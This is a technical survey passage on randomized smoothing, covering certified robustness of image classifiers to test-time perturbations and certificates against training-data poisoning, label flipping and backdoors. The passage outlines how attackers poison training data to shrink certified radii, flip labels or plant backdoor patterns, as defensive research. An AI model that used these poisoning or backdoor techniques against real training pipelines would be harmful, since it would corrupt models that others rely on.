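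In *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* (2020), Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10 and averaged the certified radius over test images of ships, counting misclassified images as zero. The average was close to 0 after ordinary training and about 0.5 after training with noise of $\sigma = 0.25$. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026), Lin, Mazumder and colleagues point out that this need for noise training makes smoothing less appealing as a wrapper for existing models. A developer can apply the theorem to a finished network without retraining it, but will usually get very small radii.

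### ImageNet results since 2019

Cohen and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, at several noise levels and certified 500 ImageNet test images. Certified accuracy was 49% at radius 0.5, 37% at 1.0, 19% at 2.0 and 12% at 3.0. No other certified defence had worked on full-size ImageNet images at the time. The larger radii required more noise, which reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 67% at $\sigma = 0.25$ to 57% at $\sigma = 0.5$ and 44% at $\sigma = 1$. Certifying one image took 110 seconds.

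Later gains came mostly from better base classifiers, with the certificate unchanged. Salman and colleagues used adversarial training, a defence that trains the network on attacked images. They attacked the smoothed classifier by searching for a perturbation that lowers the network's average confidence in the correct label over several noisy copies of the image, then trained on noisy copies of the perturbed image. This raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 49% to 56%. Attacking the base classifier alone, as ordinary adversarial training does, produced noticeably smaller certificates.

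The next large gain came from removing the noise before classification. A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to remove Gaussian noise of many strengths. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) placed a ready-made diffusion model in front of a ready-made classifier, without retraining either, and treated the pair as the base classifier. For a given $\sigma$, they found the diffusion step with the same ratio of noise to image, rescaled the noisy image to match, and ran the model once to estimate the clean image. The theorem covers the pair without a new proof. Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose to 71.1%.

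An image generator normally removes noise over many small steps. This produces sharper pictures, but Carlini and colleagues found that it also adds details that were not in the original, which can turn the subject into something else. Removing the noise in a single step leaves the image blurry but closer to the original. Training the denoiser on many noise levels also helped. On CIFAR-10 images with noise of $\sigma = 0.5$, a classifier reached 72.3% accuracy when a standard diffusion model removed the noise, compared with 60.1% when the denoiser was trained only at that level. At very high noise even a single step adds false details, so at radius 3.0 the method certified only 13.1% of images, compared with 20% for Salman and colleagues' adversarial training.

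Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) worked on this weakness in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*. If the true noise is $\sigma\epsilon$ and the denoiser estimates it as $\sigma\tilde\epsilon$, the cleaned image is $x + \sigma(\epsilon - \tilde\epsilon)$, so $\sigma$ multiplies any error in $\tilde\epsilon$. They searched for noise draws whose estimation errors most confuse the classifier and fine-tuned it on the resulting images. The table shows certified accuracy in per cent, with accuracy on unaltered images in brackets.

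| Base classifier | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues: trained on noise | 49 (67) | 37 (57) | 19 (44) | 12 (44) |
| Carlini and colleagues: denoiser and classifier, both ready-made | 71.1 (82.8) | 54.3 (77.1) | 29.5 (60.0) | 13.1 (60.0) |
| The same approach with a fine-tuned classifier, measured by Hedayatnia and colleagues | 68 (76) | 59 (76) | 39 (67) | 22 (67) |
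| Hedayatnia and colleagues: fine-tuned on the worst noise | 74 (79) | 64 (79) | 40 (68) | 29 (68) |

Cohen and colleagues' summary table pairs radius 2.0 with $\sigma = 0.5$ and an accuracy of 57%. This must be an error, because the largest radius that 100,000 samples can certify at that noise level is 1.91. For the same radius, Carlini and colleagues give 44%, which is the accuracy of the $\sigma = 1$ model.

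Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 images, so each of their percentages has a standard error of 4 or 5 points, and their 74% is not clearly better than the 71.1% that Carlini and colleagues measured on 1,000 images. The gains at radii 1.0 and 3.0 are more convincing, but more than a third of the images still have no correct certified label at radius 1.0. Smoothing still reduces accuracy. Carlini and colleagues' classifier labels 88.6% of clean images correctly without smoothing, but only 60.0% when smoothed with $\sigma = 1$.

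Choosing the noise level separately for each input could ease this trade-off. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses one smoothed model to pick $\sigma$ for an image and a second, smoothed with that $\sigma$, to classify it. An attacker could try to change the choice of $\sigma$, so the method certifies that choice too and reports the smaller of the two radii. The probability that the combined certificate is wrong is at most the sum of the two error rates. On ImageNet, the method improved on earlier results by 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, and it needs about 60% more computation per prediction.

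### The dimension barrier

The $\ell_2$ radius is poorly suited to an attacker who may change every pixel slightly. Researchers usually describe this attacker with the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the largest change to any single number. If each of $d$ numbers changes by $\epsilon$, the perturbation has an $\ell_2$ length of $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$. For a 224-by-224 colour image, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 388, so certifying against a change of eight brightness levels everywhere takes a radius of 12.2. With 100,000 samples, that radius requires $\sigma$ of at least 3.2, more than three times the full range from black to white, and no classifier could recognize much through that much noise.

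*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* proves that, for large $d$, a certificate based only on the vote shares cannot give useful certified accuracy against $\ell_\infty$ changes much larger than $1/\sqrt{d}$ with any noise distribution.

The proof does not rule out larger certificates that use more information. Suppose the base classifier is correct inside a ball around $x$ that contains 99% of the noisy copies and wrong outside it. The standard certificate gives a radius of $2.33\sigma$, but in 150,528 dimensions the smoothed prediction changes only after a shift of about $36\sigma$. Almost every noise vector is nearly perpendicular to the attacker's shift, so the shift barely increases the noisy copies' distance from the centre of the ball. The standard certificate is much smaller because it must also hold for a classifier with a flat boundary.

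A second count can tell these two cases apart. If all the noise vectors are short enough to stay inside the ball, the first classifier never makes a mistake, while the one with the flat boundary still does. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) builds a certificate from votes under two noise distributions. It proves that, with suitable noise and a base classifier that is reliable close to the input in this way, the certified $\ell_2$ radius can grow in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$. The $\ell_\infty$ radius would then no longer shrink as images get larger. The method certified larger radii than earlier certificates on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but the growth rate depends on this assumption about the base classifier, which the basic theorem doesn't need.

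### Cost, errors and abstentions

Certifying ImageNet's 50,000 validation images at 110 seconds each takes over 1,500 hours on one graphics processor, as *RRISE* (2026) also calculates. Denoisers can make certification much slower. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) timed one multi-step diffusion method at 52 minutes per image, with only 10,000 noisy copies, in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*.

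The noisy copies are independent, so many processors can share the work. A deployed system can also use PREDICT for routine answers and run CERTIFY only when someone needs a radius. But even PREDICT runs the network 100 times per answer.

Lei and colleagues reduced the computation needed for each run by training one network to give similar internal representations to an image at different noise levels, which removes the need for a separate denoiser. Their method raised certified accuracy on ImageNet by 5.3% on average compared with Carlini and colleagues' method, and cut computation by a factor of 85.

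Other methods replace most of the sampling, but this can change what the certificate guarantees. Lin and colleagues treat the network as nearly linear around the input, derive an approximate distribution of its noisy outputs and sample from that. This is almost ten times faster on standard hardware and up to 494 times faster on small devices. Their confidence bound covers only the error from sampling the approximation, so the guarantee for the real network depends on how accurate the approximation is, though they offer a theoretical argument that the certificates remain valid. *RRISE* trains a second model to estimate the radius. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes substitute certificates that take little compute. Their guarantee is marginal, which means it limits the error rate across inputs but doesn't protect each individual prediction.

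*LipNeXt* (2026) objects to the probability of error. It takes a rival approach, which provides certificates without sampling by limiting how steeply a network's output can change. At $\alpha = 0.001$, up to 50 of 50,000 smoothing certificates could be wrong on average. *LipNeXt* argues that this is unacceptable in security-critical uses and that a lower error rate would require far more samples. But reducing $\alpha$ from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number of samples needed to keep the same maximum radius. The probability of error still never reaches zero, so smoothing can't be used where a rule requires certainty.

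An attacker can also make PREDICT abstain. A perturbation slightly shorter than the certified radius can't change the smoothed label, but it can bring the vote close to a tie, where PREDICT often abstains. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the leading class keeps a clear margin. For two classes, the leading class keeps at least 70% of the votes if the perturbation is no longer than $\sigma(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \Phi^{-1}(0.7))$. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, this reduces the radius from 1.16 to 0.90. With 70% of the votes and 1,000 samples, PREDICT almost never abstains.

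### Does a certificate make a system secure?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues argue in *Position* that certified robustness doesn't yet imply model security. Researchers often describe the certified radius as a safe distance from any adversarial example. That description assumes the input is clean, which isn't guaranteed in a deployed system. If an attacker has already altered the input and the wrong label wins most of the votes, CERTIFY returns a certificate for the wrong label. A certificate therefore doesn't show whether anyone has tampered with the input.

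This objection is decisive only if nobody knows how large the attacker's changes can be. Suppose the attacker can't make a perturbation longer than 0.5, and the input that arrives has a certified radius of 1.16. The original input must lie within 0.5 of it, so the smoothed classifier gives both the same label and the attack fails. Cullen and colleagues accept that the guarantee works against an attacker with a known limit, but someone who submits images to a website has no such limit.

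Cullen and colleagues also argue that certificates can help attackers, because an attacker who knows that the radius is 1.16 can skip every smaller perturbation. They therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. This offers little protection if the attacker can run CERTIFY on a copy of the model.

They also worry that the word "guarantee" will lead developers to drop other security measures, although the certificate covers only one kind of change. Moving a photograph sideways by one pixel is invisible to a person, but if neighbouring pixels typically differ by 0.05, the move has an $\ell_2$ length of about 19, far beyond any radius in the table. Smoothing can cover some of these changes if the noise matches them. For example, random rotations could certify a range of angles, although the proof has to allow for the slight blur caused by rotating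 a digital image. A developer would still have to know in advance which kinds of change to cover.

### Poisoned training data and the certified radius

A test-time certificate applies to a network that is already trained, so it does not account for changes to the training data. Mehra and colleagues showed that an attacker who alters the training images can make the certificates almost useless. They chose one class, such as ships in CIFAR-10, and changed its training images by at most 0.03 per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, leaving the labels correct. To find the most damaging changes, they solved two nested problems. In the inner problem, they trained a network on the altered data with added noise. In the outer one, they adjusted the alterations to reduce the average certified radius of the chosen class.

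They then trained new networks from scratch on the altered data and certified 500 clean test images of ships, averaging the results over five training runs. The noise level was $\sigma = 0.25$ throughout.

| Training method | Average radius, clean data | Average radius, poisoned data |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.52 | 0.06 |
| MACER, which maximizes the certified radius directly | 0.59 | 0.38 |
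| Salman and colleagues' adversarial training | 0.50 | 0.27 |

With plain Gaussian training, the share of ship images that received both the correct label and a certificate of any size fell from 86% to 27%. Alterations designed against one training method also damaged networks trained with the others. Mehra and colleagues did not attack ImageNet because the nested optimization would have required too much computation.

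The attack had to target the certificates specifically. Poisoned images designed against ordinary training reduced an ordinary network's accuracy on the target class from 93% to below 1%, but a network trained with Gaussian noise stayed at about 88%. Training with noise therefore gave some protection against poisoning that wasn't designed to overcome it, but didn't guarantee it.

The certificates for the poisoned networks are still valid, and CERTIFY correctly reports that their predictions are fragile. But a developer who has only the poisoned data can't tell how much larger the radii would have been with clean data.

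Mehra and colleagues changed many training images slightly, so their results don't measure the influence of a single example. They also analyse a simple linear classifier with one input number and a squared-error loss, in which altering a fraction of a class by some amount has the same effect as altering the whole class by that fraction of the amount. Moving one example among 5,000 by 0.03 would therefore have very little effect. But the effect is proportional to the size of the change, so an attacker who can give that example any value can move the boundary as far as they like.

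## Treating the whole training run as the function to be smoothed

Rosenfeld and colleagues applied the smoothing proof to the training process so they could certify predictions against changes in the training data. Their base function trains a classifier on a noisy training set and returns the classifier's label for one fixed, noise-free test input.

In its plainest form the method has four steps:

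1. Make many noisy copies of the training set.
2. Train a separate classifier on each copy.
3. Let every classifier vote on the test input.
4. Convert the leading label's vote share into the largest change to the training data that cannot overturn the result.

The noisy training sets don't depend on the test input, so the same classifiers can vote on every one, whereas test-time smoothing needs fresh noisy copies of each image. But each vote now requires a whole training run instead of one pass through a trained network. Rosenfeld calls this "wildly intractable" for deep networks, since a useful bound takes thousands of votes.

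### A guarantee for any kind of noise

Let $\mu$ be the distribution of noisy training sets made from the actual data, and $\rho$ the distribution made from the altered data. Let $p$ be the winning label's vote share under $\mu$. Rosenfeld and colleagues define a smoothing guarantee as a pair: a distance $d$ between distributions and a margin function $m$. For every base function with two possible answers, the majority must be the same under $\mu$ and $\rho$ whenever

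$$d(\mu,\rho) \le m(p).$$

The Gaussian theorem has this form, with $d = \|\delta\|_2/\sigma$ and $m(p) = \Phi^{-1}(p)$. A second pair works for any noise at all. It uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio between two distributions:

$$d(\mu,\rho) = \mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\mu), \qquad m(p) = -\tfrac12\log\left(4p(1-p)\right).$$

The margin function comes from a short argument. Training and voting only process the noisy data, and processing can't increase the divergence. To overturn the majority, the attacker must bring the vote share from $p$ down to one half. The divergence between a fair coin and a coin that lands heads with probability $p$ is

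$$\tfrac12\log\frac{1/2}{p} + \tfrac12\log\frac{1/2}{1-p} = -\tfrac12\log\left(4p(1-p)\right).$$

If the two distributions of training sets are closer than this, the vote can't have reached a tie.

This generality makes the certified radius smaller. In the earlier example with $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, the divergence rule gives a radius of 0.90, while the exact Gaussian radius is 1.16.

### Certifying against flipped labels

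In a label-flipping attack, the attacker changes some training labels but not the inputs, for example by marking legitimate emails as spam to mislead a filter. Rosenfeld and colleagues defend against this by adding random noise to the labels. For two classes, they flip each of the $n$ labels independently with probability $q < 1/2$.

Suppose the attacker changes $r$ labels. The other $n-r$ noisy labels have the same distribution as before and add nothing to the divergence. Each changed label contributes

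$$(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{q} + q\log\frac{q}{1-q} = (1-2q)\log\frac{1-q}{q}.$$

The total is $r$ times this amount. Setting it against the margin function shows that the prediction can't change as long as

$$r \le \frac{\log\left(4p(1-p)\right)}{2(1-2q)\log\frac{q}{1-q}}.$$

With $p = 0.99$ and $q = 0.3$, the right-hand side is 4.8, so the prediction is certified against up to 4 flipped labels. With the same vote share and $q = 0.1$, it is 0.92, so the formula does not certify the prediction against even one flipped label.

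More noise thus certifies more flips for a given vote share, but it also makes the training labels worse. At $q = 0.3$, nearly a third of the labels in every training set are wrong, and many classifiers will not reach a vote share of 0.99.

### The exact bound for one label

The failure at $q = 0.1$ comes from a weakness in the divergence rule, since the Neyman-Pearson argument shows that the prediction is safe against one flip.

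Suppose the attacker changes one label from "dog" to "fish". In the noisy copies of the original data, that label is "dog" with probability 0.9 and "fish" with probability 0.1. In the noisy copies of the altered data, these probabilities are reversed. Every other label has the same distribution in both. The likelihood ratio of altered to original data therefore takes only two values, 1/9 where the noisy label is "dog" and 9 where it is "fish".

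A training set can become at most nine times as likely as it was before the attack. The votes against the winning label make up a share $1-p$, and in the worst case they all come from training sets in which the label reads "fish". Their share then grows ninefold. The winner keeps its majority if $9(1-p) < \tfrac12$, which means $p > 0.944$. For general $q$, the condition is

$$1-p < \frac{q}{2(1-q)}.$$

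At $p = 0.99$, one flip can raise the opposing share from 1% to at most 9%, so the winner keeps at least 91% of the votes whatever the training procedure does with the labels. A second flip could raise the opposing share to 81%, so the exact certified radius is 1.

In *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*, Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019) give the method for any number of changes. They developed it for discrete inputs, such as pixels with a fixed set of brightness levels. They group noisy outcomes with the same likelihood ratio and sort the groups. Then they assign the winner's votes to the groups in order, starting with the outcomes whose probability the attack reduces by the largest factor, until the assigned votes add up to $p$. The probability of those outcomes under the altered data is the smallest vote share the winner can have. Applying the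 method to labels gives the exact columns below, which can be compared with the divergence rule.

| Flip probability $q$ | Share needed to certify one flip, divergence rule | Share needed, exact | Flips certified at $p = 0.99$, divergence rule | Flips certified, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.851 | 0.786 | 4 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 0.9925 | 0.944 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.99997 | 0.995 | 0 | 0 |

Rosenfeld and colleagues likewise found that the exact method certifies about twice as many flips for a given vote share, though it takes more computation in advance.

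The exact bound also limits how far one label can move the vote share when the vote is close. The largest possible movement is $1-2q$, which is 80 percentage points at $q = 0.1$ and 40 points at $q = 0.3$. A single label can therefore have a large effect on a divided vote, even though it can move a 99% share by at most 8 points at $q = 0.1$.

With more than two classes, the noise can flip a label to any of the others, so only some flips produce the label the attacker chose. The noise therefore hides the attacker's change less well. For ten classes, the largest likelihood ratio is $9(1-q)/q$, compared with $(1-q)/q$ for two.

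### Avoiding thousands of training runs

Rosenfeld and colleagues made the method affordable by choosing a very simple training procedure. They assume a fixed feature map $h$ that turns each input into a short list of numbers, and they fit a linear function of these features to the labels 0 and 1 by least squares. If $X$ is the matrix of training features and $y$ the list of labels, the fitted weights are $(X^TX)^{-1}X^Ty$. The score of a test input $x$ is then

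$$s = \alpha^T y, \qquad \alpha = X(X^TX)^{-1}h(x)^T,$$

and the classifier predicts class 1 if $s \ge \tfrac12$.

The list $\alpha$ depends on the features but not on the labels, so it has to be computed only once for each test input. Retraining on new noisy labels $\tilde y$ then amounts to multiplying each label by its weight in $\alpha$ and adding the results.

Even this sum doesn't have to be sampled. The vote share of class 1 is the probability that $\alpha^T\tilde y$ is at least one half, and $\alpha^T\tilde y$ is a sum of independent terms. For any $t > 0$, the quantity $e^{t(1/2-\alpha^T\tilde y)}$ is at least 1 whenever the score is one half or less. Its average is therefore an upper limit on the probability of a vote for class 0. Because the terms are independent, the average splits into a product:

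$$\Pr\left[\alpha^T\tilde y \le \tfrac12\right] \le \min_{t>0}\ e^{t/2}\prod_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-t\alpha_i\tilde y_i}\right].$$

This is the Chernoff bound. A computer can find the best $t$ quickly, and substituting the result into the divergence formula gives $r$. The certificate holds with certainty because no sampling error remains.

The calculation can also establish opposing vote shares too small to establish by sampling in practice. In one experiment the flip probability was $q = 0.0001$. At that level, the divergence rule certifies a single flip only if the opposing vote share is below about 2.5 in a billion. Showing this by sampling, with a permitted error probability of $\alpha = 0.001$, would require nearly 3 billion trained classifiers to all agree.

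With 1,800 labels and such a small $q$, about five in six noisy training sets contain no flipped label. The certificate is then close to a check that no small group of flips would change the ordinary, unsmoothed classifier. For two-class least squares, this can be checked more directly. Flipping label $i$ moves the score up or down by exactly $\alpha_i$, so adding up the weights, most damaging first, gives the exact number of flips needed to cross one half.

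Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, take this kind of direct approach for much larger models. They compute exact label-flip certificates for infinitely wide neural networks, whose training is equivalent to a known mathematical formula. They argue that smoothing gives overly cautious guarantees because it treats the training procedure as a black box, and they describe the method of Rosenfeld and colleagues as limited to linear classifiers. That limit is computational, since the theorem also covers neural networks but applying it to them would require training a large number of networks.

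Rosenfeld and colleagues also add a penalty on large weights to the least-squares fit, which replaces $X^TX$ with $X^TX + \lambda I$. On handwritten digits, the penalty reduced accuracy somewhat but made the votes agree more often, so the method certified predictions against many more label flips. They set $\lambda$ with a formula that includes how badly the model fits the labels. Strictly, the certificate assumes that $\lambda$ stays the same when the attacker changes those labels, so a careful user would fix $\lambda$ in advance.

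### Results on images and film reviews

The features must not depend on the labels the attacker can change. For Dogfish, a two-class task with 900 training images each of dogs and fish, Rosenfeld and colleagues used a network trained on ImageNet after removing all dog and fish images. For telling the handwritten digits 1 and 7 apart, they used a network trained on the other eight digits. For CIFAR-10, they learned features from the images without using labels. The fifth dataset, IMDB, contains film reviews to classify as positive or negative.

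The table shows certified accuracy in per cent, using the best of the tested noise levels for each entry.

| Dataset | Classes | Training examples | 1 flip | 10 flips | 100 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogfish | 2 | 1,800 | 93.7 | 86.7 | 51.7 |
| MNIST, digits 1 and 7 | 2 | 13,007 | 94.0 | 93.2 | 89.2 |
| MNIST, all digits | 10 | 60,000 | 57.1 | 57.0 | 52.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 50,000 | 71.8 | 71.6 | 62.3 |
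| IMDB reviews | 2 | 25,000 | 75.9 | 70.3 | 53.9 |

A classifier that always gives the same answer is immune to every flip. It would score about 50% on the two-class tasks and 10% on the ten-class tasks, so the results for 100 flips on Dogfish and IMDB, which are both two-class, are hardly better than that classifier's.

The best noise level varied widely. On the digits 1 and 7, $q = 0.3$ gave the highest certified accuracy up to 500 flips. On CIFAR-10, flipping so many labels reduced the predictions almost to chance, and $q = 0.012$ worked best. That setting certified half of the test images against 175 flips. (The paper's text gives $q = 0.12$ for this result, but its table of results fits only the smaller value.)

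For comparison, the researchers attacked ordinary networks with only the last layer trained on the task. On Dogfish, they could change the prediction for more than 99% of test images with at most 23 flips, chosen separately for each image. The smoothed classifier certified 81.3% of test images against 23 flips. On the two digits, flipping 4% of the labels made the ordinary network worse than random guessing, while the smoothed classifier certified about 75% of test images.

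Smoothing's advantage is much less clear for a single flipped label. The ordinary Dogfish network still classified 93.7% of images correctly after the best one-label attack the team could find, which matches the certified accuracy. On the two digits, the ordinary network kept 99.0% accuracy, 5 points above the certified 94.0%. These attacks were simple, so the ordinary networks' true worst-case accuracy may be lower. The certificate's main benefit here is that its accuracy figures are proven.

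Rosenfeld and colleagues also attacked their own classifier on the two digits. Its accuracy under attack was less than 10 percentage points above its certified accuracy, so the certificates can't understate its worst-case accuracy by more than that.

They suggest that their method also defends against attacks that alter an image but keep its label, such as the dog-and-fish attack. They reason that an image whose features no longer match its label is equivalent to an image with the wrong label. This claim goes too far, because the certificate holds $\alpha$ fixed, and changing the features of one training image changes $X$ and therefore the weight of every label. An image with extreme features can affect the fit far more than any flipped label.

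### Adding noise to the training images

Certifying against changed images requires adding noise to the images. In *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2020) combined the entire training set and the test image into one list, with an entry for every pixel and every label. They reduced each pixel to black or white, flipped each entry with probability 0.1 and trained a small network on the result. The certified radius is the number of entries an attacker may change anywhere in the list.

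Wang and colleagues tested the idea on 100 training images of the digits 1 and 7, using 10,000 trained networks. The method certified 36% of test images against 2 changed entries. They conclude that certification is possible in theory but that existing smoothing methods have limited effectiveness against backdoors.

The exact label-flip bound shows why the radius is so small. Two changed entries can make a noisy dataset $9^2 = 81$ times as likely, and three can make it 729 times as likely. To certify three changes, the opposing vote share must be below 0.069%. Even a unanimous vote of 10,000 networks doesn't quite establish that at $\alpha = 0.001$, so 2 was the largest radius this experiment could have certified. Beyond three, each of the next few changes would require about nine times as many networks as the one before. A certificate covering any replacement of one training image and its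 label would need a radius of 785, because the replacement can change that many entries.

Because the same networks vote on every test image, an unlucky set of networks can also invalidate many certificates at once. Wang and colleagues point out that dividing the permitted probability of error among the test images solves this. All the certificates then hold simultaneously with the stated confidence, though the vote-share bounds become slightly smaller.

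Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, used Gaussian noise instead. They add independent noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to every number in every training image, train a network on each noisy dataset and take the majority vote. A dataset of $n$ images with $d$ numbers each is simply a point in a space of $nd$ dimensions, so the Gaussian theorem applies with little change. If $\delta_i$ is the change to training image $i$, the prediction can't change as long as

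$$\|\delta_1\|_2^2 + \dots + \|\delta_n\|_2^2 < R^2,$$

where $R$ is the usual Gaussian radius for this $\sigma$ and these vote shares. The formula for $R$ doesn't contain the size of the training set. If the attacker adds the same pattern $\delta$ to $r$ images, the total change has length $\sqrt{r}\,\|\delta\|_2$, so the pattern may be larger when fewer images contain it.

The guarantee is that the networks give a test image the same label as they would have if nobody had put the attacker's pattern into the training images. This holds even if the test image contains the pattern. The guarantee doesn't protect against changed training labels, because the comparison keeps the labels as the attacker set them.

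Networks trained only on noisy images perform badly on a clean test image, so Weber and colleagues add noise to the test image too. They calculate this noise from a fingerprint of each trained network's file. The same network always receives the same noise, so the noise is part of the base function and the proof still holds. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, adding this noise raised certified accuracy at small radii from around 20% to around 80%.

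In the main experiments, the team fine-tuned already trained networks on small samples, such as 50 images for CIFAR-10. The certificates cover only this fine-tuning data. The attacker's pattern had a length of 0.1, enough to change one number in an image by 25 brightness levels. The table gives results for a one-pixel pattern. The last two columns count only test images on which the attack had fooled an ordinarily trained network.

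| Dataset | $\sigma$ | Networks | Clean accuracy, ordinary | Clean accuracy, smoothed | Correct under attack, smoothed | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.5 | 1,000 | 92.7% | 92.6% | 41.2% | 23.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.2 | 1,000 | 59.9% | 56.7% | 42.9% | 24.5% |
| ImageNette | 0.2 | 200 | 93.0% | 91.6% | 38.6% | 15.9% |

Smoothing loses little clean accuracy, but the certificate covers only a small set of attacks. With 1,000 networks, the radius can't exceed $2.46\sigma$, which is 0.49 for CIFAR-10, so even when the networks vote unanimously, the certificate covers a pattern of length 0.1 in at most 24 training images.

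As with least squares, a simple enough model makes the sampling unnecessary. Weber and colleagues found an exact calculation for nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label a test input by a vote among the most similar training examples. Their method worked fairly well for a spam filter with 57 numbers per email, certifying 33% to 42% of the successfully attacked inputs, but it certified less than 2% on raw images.

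### Why noise can't cover a replaced example

An attacker who replaces a training example may change every number in it. A CIFAR-10 image has $32 \times 32 \times 3 = 3{,}072$ numbers between 0 and 1, so two images can be as far apart as $\sqrt{3{,}072} \approx 55$. The largest radius in the CIFAR-10 experiment was 0.49, less than a hundredth of that distance.

For a vote share of 0.99, the Gaussian radius is $2.33\sigma$. To cover a distance of 55, $\sigma$ must be about 24, which is 24 times the full range from black to white. If the replacement image is less extreme and differs by 0.3 in every pixel value, it lies about 17 away, and $\sigma$ must still be about 7.

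A network might learn something from such noisy images by combining many of them, but averaging them would leave a lot of noise. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images of each class, so averaging all the images of one class would reduce the noise from 24 to about 0.34 per number, still a third of the full brightness range. The average would also blur together airplanes of every shape and position, so it would show little detail even without the noise.

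The noise has to be this large because the theorem has to hold for every possible training procedure, including one that ignores all the images except the altered one. To protect against that procedure, the noise must hide each image individually. Real training methods draw on thousands of examples, which usually dilutes the effect of any one, but a certificate based only on vote shares can't reflect this.

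Adding more noise to the images would not protect against a changed label either. If the labels carry no noise, the change appears in every noisy copy of the dataset. No noisy copy of the original dataset can then match one of the changed dataset, so even a unanimous vote certifies nothing. Adding or removing an example causes the same problem because it changes the number of examples in every copy. Certifying against the replacement of an example therefore requires noise on the labels as well as the images, and even that cannot certify against addition or removal.

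*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* reaches a similar conclusion about RAB. RAB's $\sigma$ must grow in proportion to the size of each change and to the square root of the number of changed examples, which, according to the paper, is likely to "destroy predictive performance". In the paper's retest of RAB on the digits 1 and 7, the attacker could change each poisoned image and the test image by a length of 1. Certified accuracy became trivial once the attacker could poison more than 0.5% of the training set, or about 65 images.

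In the same experiments, label noise was especially harmful because the label is the only part of an example that specifies what the model should learn. The thousands of pixel values in a noisy image still show roughly what it depicts, but a flipped label is simply wrong. Adding label noise to a method that trains on random subsets of the data improved the certificates only on two-class tasks. Random subsets already cover replacement of a whole example, since an example left out of the training set can't affect the model, however extreme its contents.

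## Voting among models trained on parts of the data

If many models each train on a small part of the data, any one example affects only a few of them, and the rest vote as they would have without it. Two papers use this idea to derive certificates. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jia, Cao and Gong, 2020) draws the parts at random, while *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the data into fixed parts that don't overlap.

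### How far one example can move a vote share

Bagging, a method from the 1990s for combining models, trains each model on $k$ examples drawn at random with replacement from the $n$ training examples. The models then vote. Here the randomness behind the vote share $p_c(D)$ includes the choice of subsample.

Suppose an attacker replaces example number 17, turning $D$ into $D'$. Each subsample corresponds to a list of $k$ positions between 1 and $n$. Use the same list, and the same random seed for training, with both datasets. If 17 isn't on the list, the two subsamples are identical, and so are the two models and their votes. The votes can differ only when the list contains 17. A single draw misses that position with probability $1-1/n$, so all $k$ draws miss it with probability $(1-1/n)^k$. Therefore

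$$|p_c(D) - p_c(D')| \le 1-\left(1-\frac1n\right)^k.$$

For CIFAR-10, with $n = 50{,}000$ and $k = 500$, the right-hand side is 0.00995, so replacing one image can change a vote share by at most about 1 percentage point. The bound holds for every class, test input, training algorithm and replacement. By comparison, under label noise with a flip probability of 0.1, changing a single label can move a divided vote by up to 80 percentage points.

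The same bound covers removing an example, because subsamples of the smaller dataset have the same distribution as the subsamples of $D$ that miss that example. For an added example, $n+1$ replaces $n$. These bounds are for the most influential example, and the average change over the whole training set is far smaller.

The bound is useful only when $k$ is much smaller than $n$. Ordinary bagging draws as many examples as the dataset contains ($k = n$), so each example appears in about 63% of the models, and the bound allows it to change a vote share by up to about 63 percentage points.

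Certifying a label requires comparing the vote shares of the two leading classes. If these are 0.6 and 0.3, one replacement can move 0.00995 from the leader to the runner-up, which narrows the gap of 0.3 by 0.0199, so the leader survives 15 replacements. This count can be improved slightly because a subsample with two replaced examples still produces only one vote. The chance that a subsample contains any of $r$ replaced examples is $1-(1-r/n)^k$, and the label is safe while twice this chance is below 0.3. Twice the chance is 0.296 for 16 replacements and 0.313 for 17, so the certified radius is 16.

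### What the Neyman-Pearson argument adds

Jia and colleagues get the same 16 from the Neyman-Pearson lemma. They divide the possible subsamples into those that only the original data can produce, those that only the altered data can produce, and those that both can produce. When the attacker only replaces examples, each subsample in the shared group is as likely after the attack as before, so that group's votes don't change. In the worst case, every model trained on a subsample containing a removed example voted for the leader, and every model trained on a subsample containing a replacement votes for the runner-up.

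They also prove that this worst case can occur. For any larger number of changes, some training algorithm has the same vote shares on the clean data but loses its majority or ties on the altered data. For replacements, the lemma raises the number certified from the simple sum's 15 to only 16. Its main contribution is the proof that vote shares alone can't certify a 17th.

It helps more with other kinds of change. With the same shares of 0.6 and 0.3, the leader stays ahead after as many as 26 additions or 35 removals. Removing an example can take votes from the leader but can't create new ones for the runner-up. Adding an example can create votes for the runner-up, but these displace votes from all classes in proportion, whereas a replacement can take them all from the leader.

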